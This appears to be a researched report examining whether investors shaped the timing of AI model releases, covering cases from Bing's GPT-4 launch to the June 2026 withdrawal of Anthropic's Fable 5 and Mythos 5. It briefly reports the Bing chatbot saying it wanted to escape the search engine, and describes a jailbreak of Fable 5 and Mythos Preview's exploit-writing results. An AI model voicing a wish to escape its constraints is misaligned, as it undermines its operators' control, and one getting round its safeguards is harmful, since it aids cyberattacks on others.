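Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a competitor. Within days, it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. The public therefore first used GPT-4 through an investor's product, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name on 14 March.

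Microsoft's licence let it release a product based on OpenAI's model without asking OpenAI for a date. This is the clearest case of an investor affecting when a model reached the public. Microsoft has confirmed the unreviewed test, but the claim that it ignored OpenAI's advice about the launch comes only from reports. Microsoft was probably motivated more by competition with Google in search than by the value of its OpenAI stake.

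### A revenue target and a subscription

In mid-January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Sam Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, according to documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that GeekWire examined. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month, but said he could be flexible and asked if Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best".

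The paid plan began on 1 February. Nadella's message shows an investor's preference about timing, but it probably had little effect because Altman already wanted to move quickly. OpenAI had run out of computing capacity and was turning users away. The plan also added little risk, since ChatGPT was already available to the public for free.

An earlier revenue target is more relevant to safety. Mira Murati testified about notes she made in 2022, when she was an OpenAI vice president. At the time, the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

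Murati testified under oath and drew on notes from the time, but her testimony is second-hand evidence of what Microsoft's executives said. It shows that OpenAI's staff believed their funding depended on sales. GeekWire reports that OpenAI responded by hiring more sales and marketing staff and building up its business with large companies. A company whose funding depends on sales has a reason to release products sooner, but any effect on a particular model's release date is inferred.

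ChatGPT, launched that November, doesn't fit the revenue explanation very well. OpenAI offered it free, and Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. Microsoft had a contractual veto over certain "Major Decisions" at OpenAI, but GeekWire's examples are changes of structure, payouts and mergers, not releases.

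### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders chose a launch date in May 2024, and testers had to fit the framework's evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Sun Journal, reprinting a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that three people described pressure on the safety team to finish in time, and that one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

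A member of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April, it had also agreed a fallback plan with Murati, by then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

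The fallback was a sensible precaution, and it shows how firmly OpenAI held to the release date, since a bad result would have changed which version it released but not necessarily when. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results, and this short time made it harder to give useful advice.

There is little evidence that the model itself was dangerous. Staff expected it to pass, and OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts helped assess its risks. The company rated its risk "medium", the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release. But it did not publish the detailed results until 8 August, in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), almost three months after the launch, so outsiders could not check them beforehand.

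OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is a likely reason the date was fixed. There is no evidence that an investor asked for that date. OpenAI has never published an estimate of what waiting would have cost. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

### From six months to a few days

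In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers just days to evaluate its latest models, including o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

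The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because by 2025 labs could automate many tests that people used to run by hand, and a tester who gets the final version for only a few days may have spent months on earlier ones. But automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has thought to look for. An outside expert with only a few days is less likely to discover an unexpected way to misuse a model, and OpenAI has less time to fix whatever the expert finds.

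According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources blamed the shortened tests on competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. None of the published conditions of SoftBank's recent investment involved a model release, so there is no evidence that an investor shortened the tests.

A more serious allegation came in 2026, when Musk's lawyer contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer asked a governance expert paid by Musk's side to assume this was true. The expert said that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that Altman did this, and the jury ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time.

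### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it chose to use the model for safety research first, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models narrowed. It worried more about setting off a race to build more powerful systems than about what people might do with Claude.

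Anthropic's wait to release Claude may have been very expensive. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Nobody can know how many of them Claude would have attracted, or whether a small company with few chips could have served them. Waiting may also have been easier because Anthropic didn't have a finished product.

No source shows an investor asking Anthropic to release Claude sooner. Most of the money Anthropic had raised by then came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded work on AI safety. Its computing bills were also far smaller than they are now. The episode is good evidence that a lab can hold back a model at a high cost, but little evidence about whether Anthropic would do so under its present investors.

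### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public. According to Fortune (2026), the company feared that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. In tests on security flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning.

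Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic lists eleven outside launch partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip companies (Nvidia and Broadcom), three networking and security firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access.

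Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic's main strategic investors at the time, were among the first to use the model. Broadcom bought Anthropic stock later, in November. Early access let these companies repair their products before attackers had comparable tools and gave Google and Microsoft an early look at a competitor's best model.

Security needs are enough to explain why Anthropic gave some of its investors early access. Much of the world's software runs on these companies' clouds, chips and operating systems, so any serious plan to protect it would involve them. The early-access list also included organizations with no known stake in Anthropic, such as Apple and the Linux Foundation, but not the venture funds that own large stakes. No source shows that an investor asked for early access or for an earlier public release.

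By restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave up sales of its best model, and it committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. But withholding the model also saved scarce computing capacity, and the publicity probably helped Anthropic's reputation with investors. The company had closed a $65 billion funding round by mid-June, so the limits on Mythos had not deterred investors.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

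### The withdrawals of June 2026

Fable 5 stayed available for less than four days. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

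The next afternoon, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

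The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It says the model found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, says the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

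Officials objected as much to Anthropic's reaction as to the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). One official claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, which a source close to Anthropic denied (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks's account and Anthropic's complaint that it received almost no detail could both be accurate, since a company given 90 minutes and so little information might well refuse to act.

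#### Amazon's part

According to press reports, a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, led to the withdrawal of the company's best models. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a similar account from *The Wall Street Journal*, but Amazon has declined to discuss its conversations with the government, and Sacks referred only to a "trusted partner".

Nobody has reported that Jassy asked for the models to be withdrawn. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading lab's models, and Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected the export controls. Amazon stood to lose money from a withdrawal because it owns a stake in Anthropic and sells Claude. But it also makes competing models and sells heavily to the government, so its interests conflicted.

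The government might have acted without Amazon. At least five other companies called officials, Axios reports, and the National Security Agency had been pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government's relations with Anthropic had also worsened when the company gave Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Amazon's call may therefore have influenced the timing of the 12 June order more than the decision to issue it.

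#### Cost and consequences

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). If the two models would have provided a fifth of Anthropic's sales, the interruption of almost 19 days cost it around $0.5 billion at the second quarter's rate of revenue. Customers may also have become warier of depending on models that could suddenly become unavailable. The lasting damage seems small, since revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter.

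Amazon, one of the investors best placed to press for the models' return, stepped back from the negotiations. No source shows another investor asking the government or Anthropic for a return date.

The order also affected other labs. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration first. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No investor is known to have been involved in that decision. Anthropic had said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

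### The cases side by side

The last column grades the evidence that an investor asked for a release date or set one itself.

| Case | What happened | Most likely reason for the timing | Evidence of an investor's role in the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022–23 | Microsoft tested it in India without the joint board's approval, then launched it before OpenAI did | Microsoft's competition with Google | Documented for the test; reported for the launch against OpenAI's advice |
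| ChatGPT subscription, 2023 | OpenAI began charging within weeks | Lack of computing capacity | Documented, but not for a model |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI fitted its tests into one week | A fixed launch date, probably because of Google | Absent |
| o3, 2025 | Testers had days instead of months | Competition | Absent |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Anthropic withheld it for about a year | Fear of starting a race | Absent |
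| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, including four investors | Risk of cyberattacks | Absent |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July | US export controls | Reported that Amazon's warning prompted the order; absent that it sought a withdrawal |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI limited its first release | US government request | Absent |
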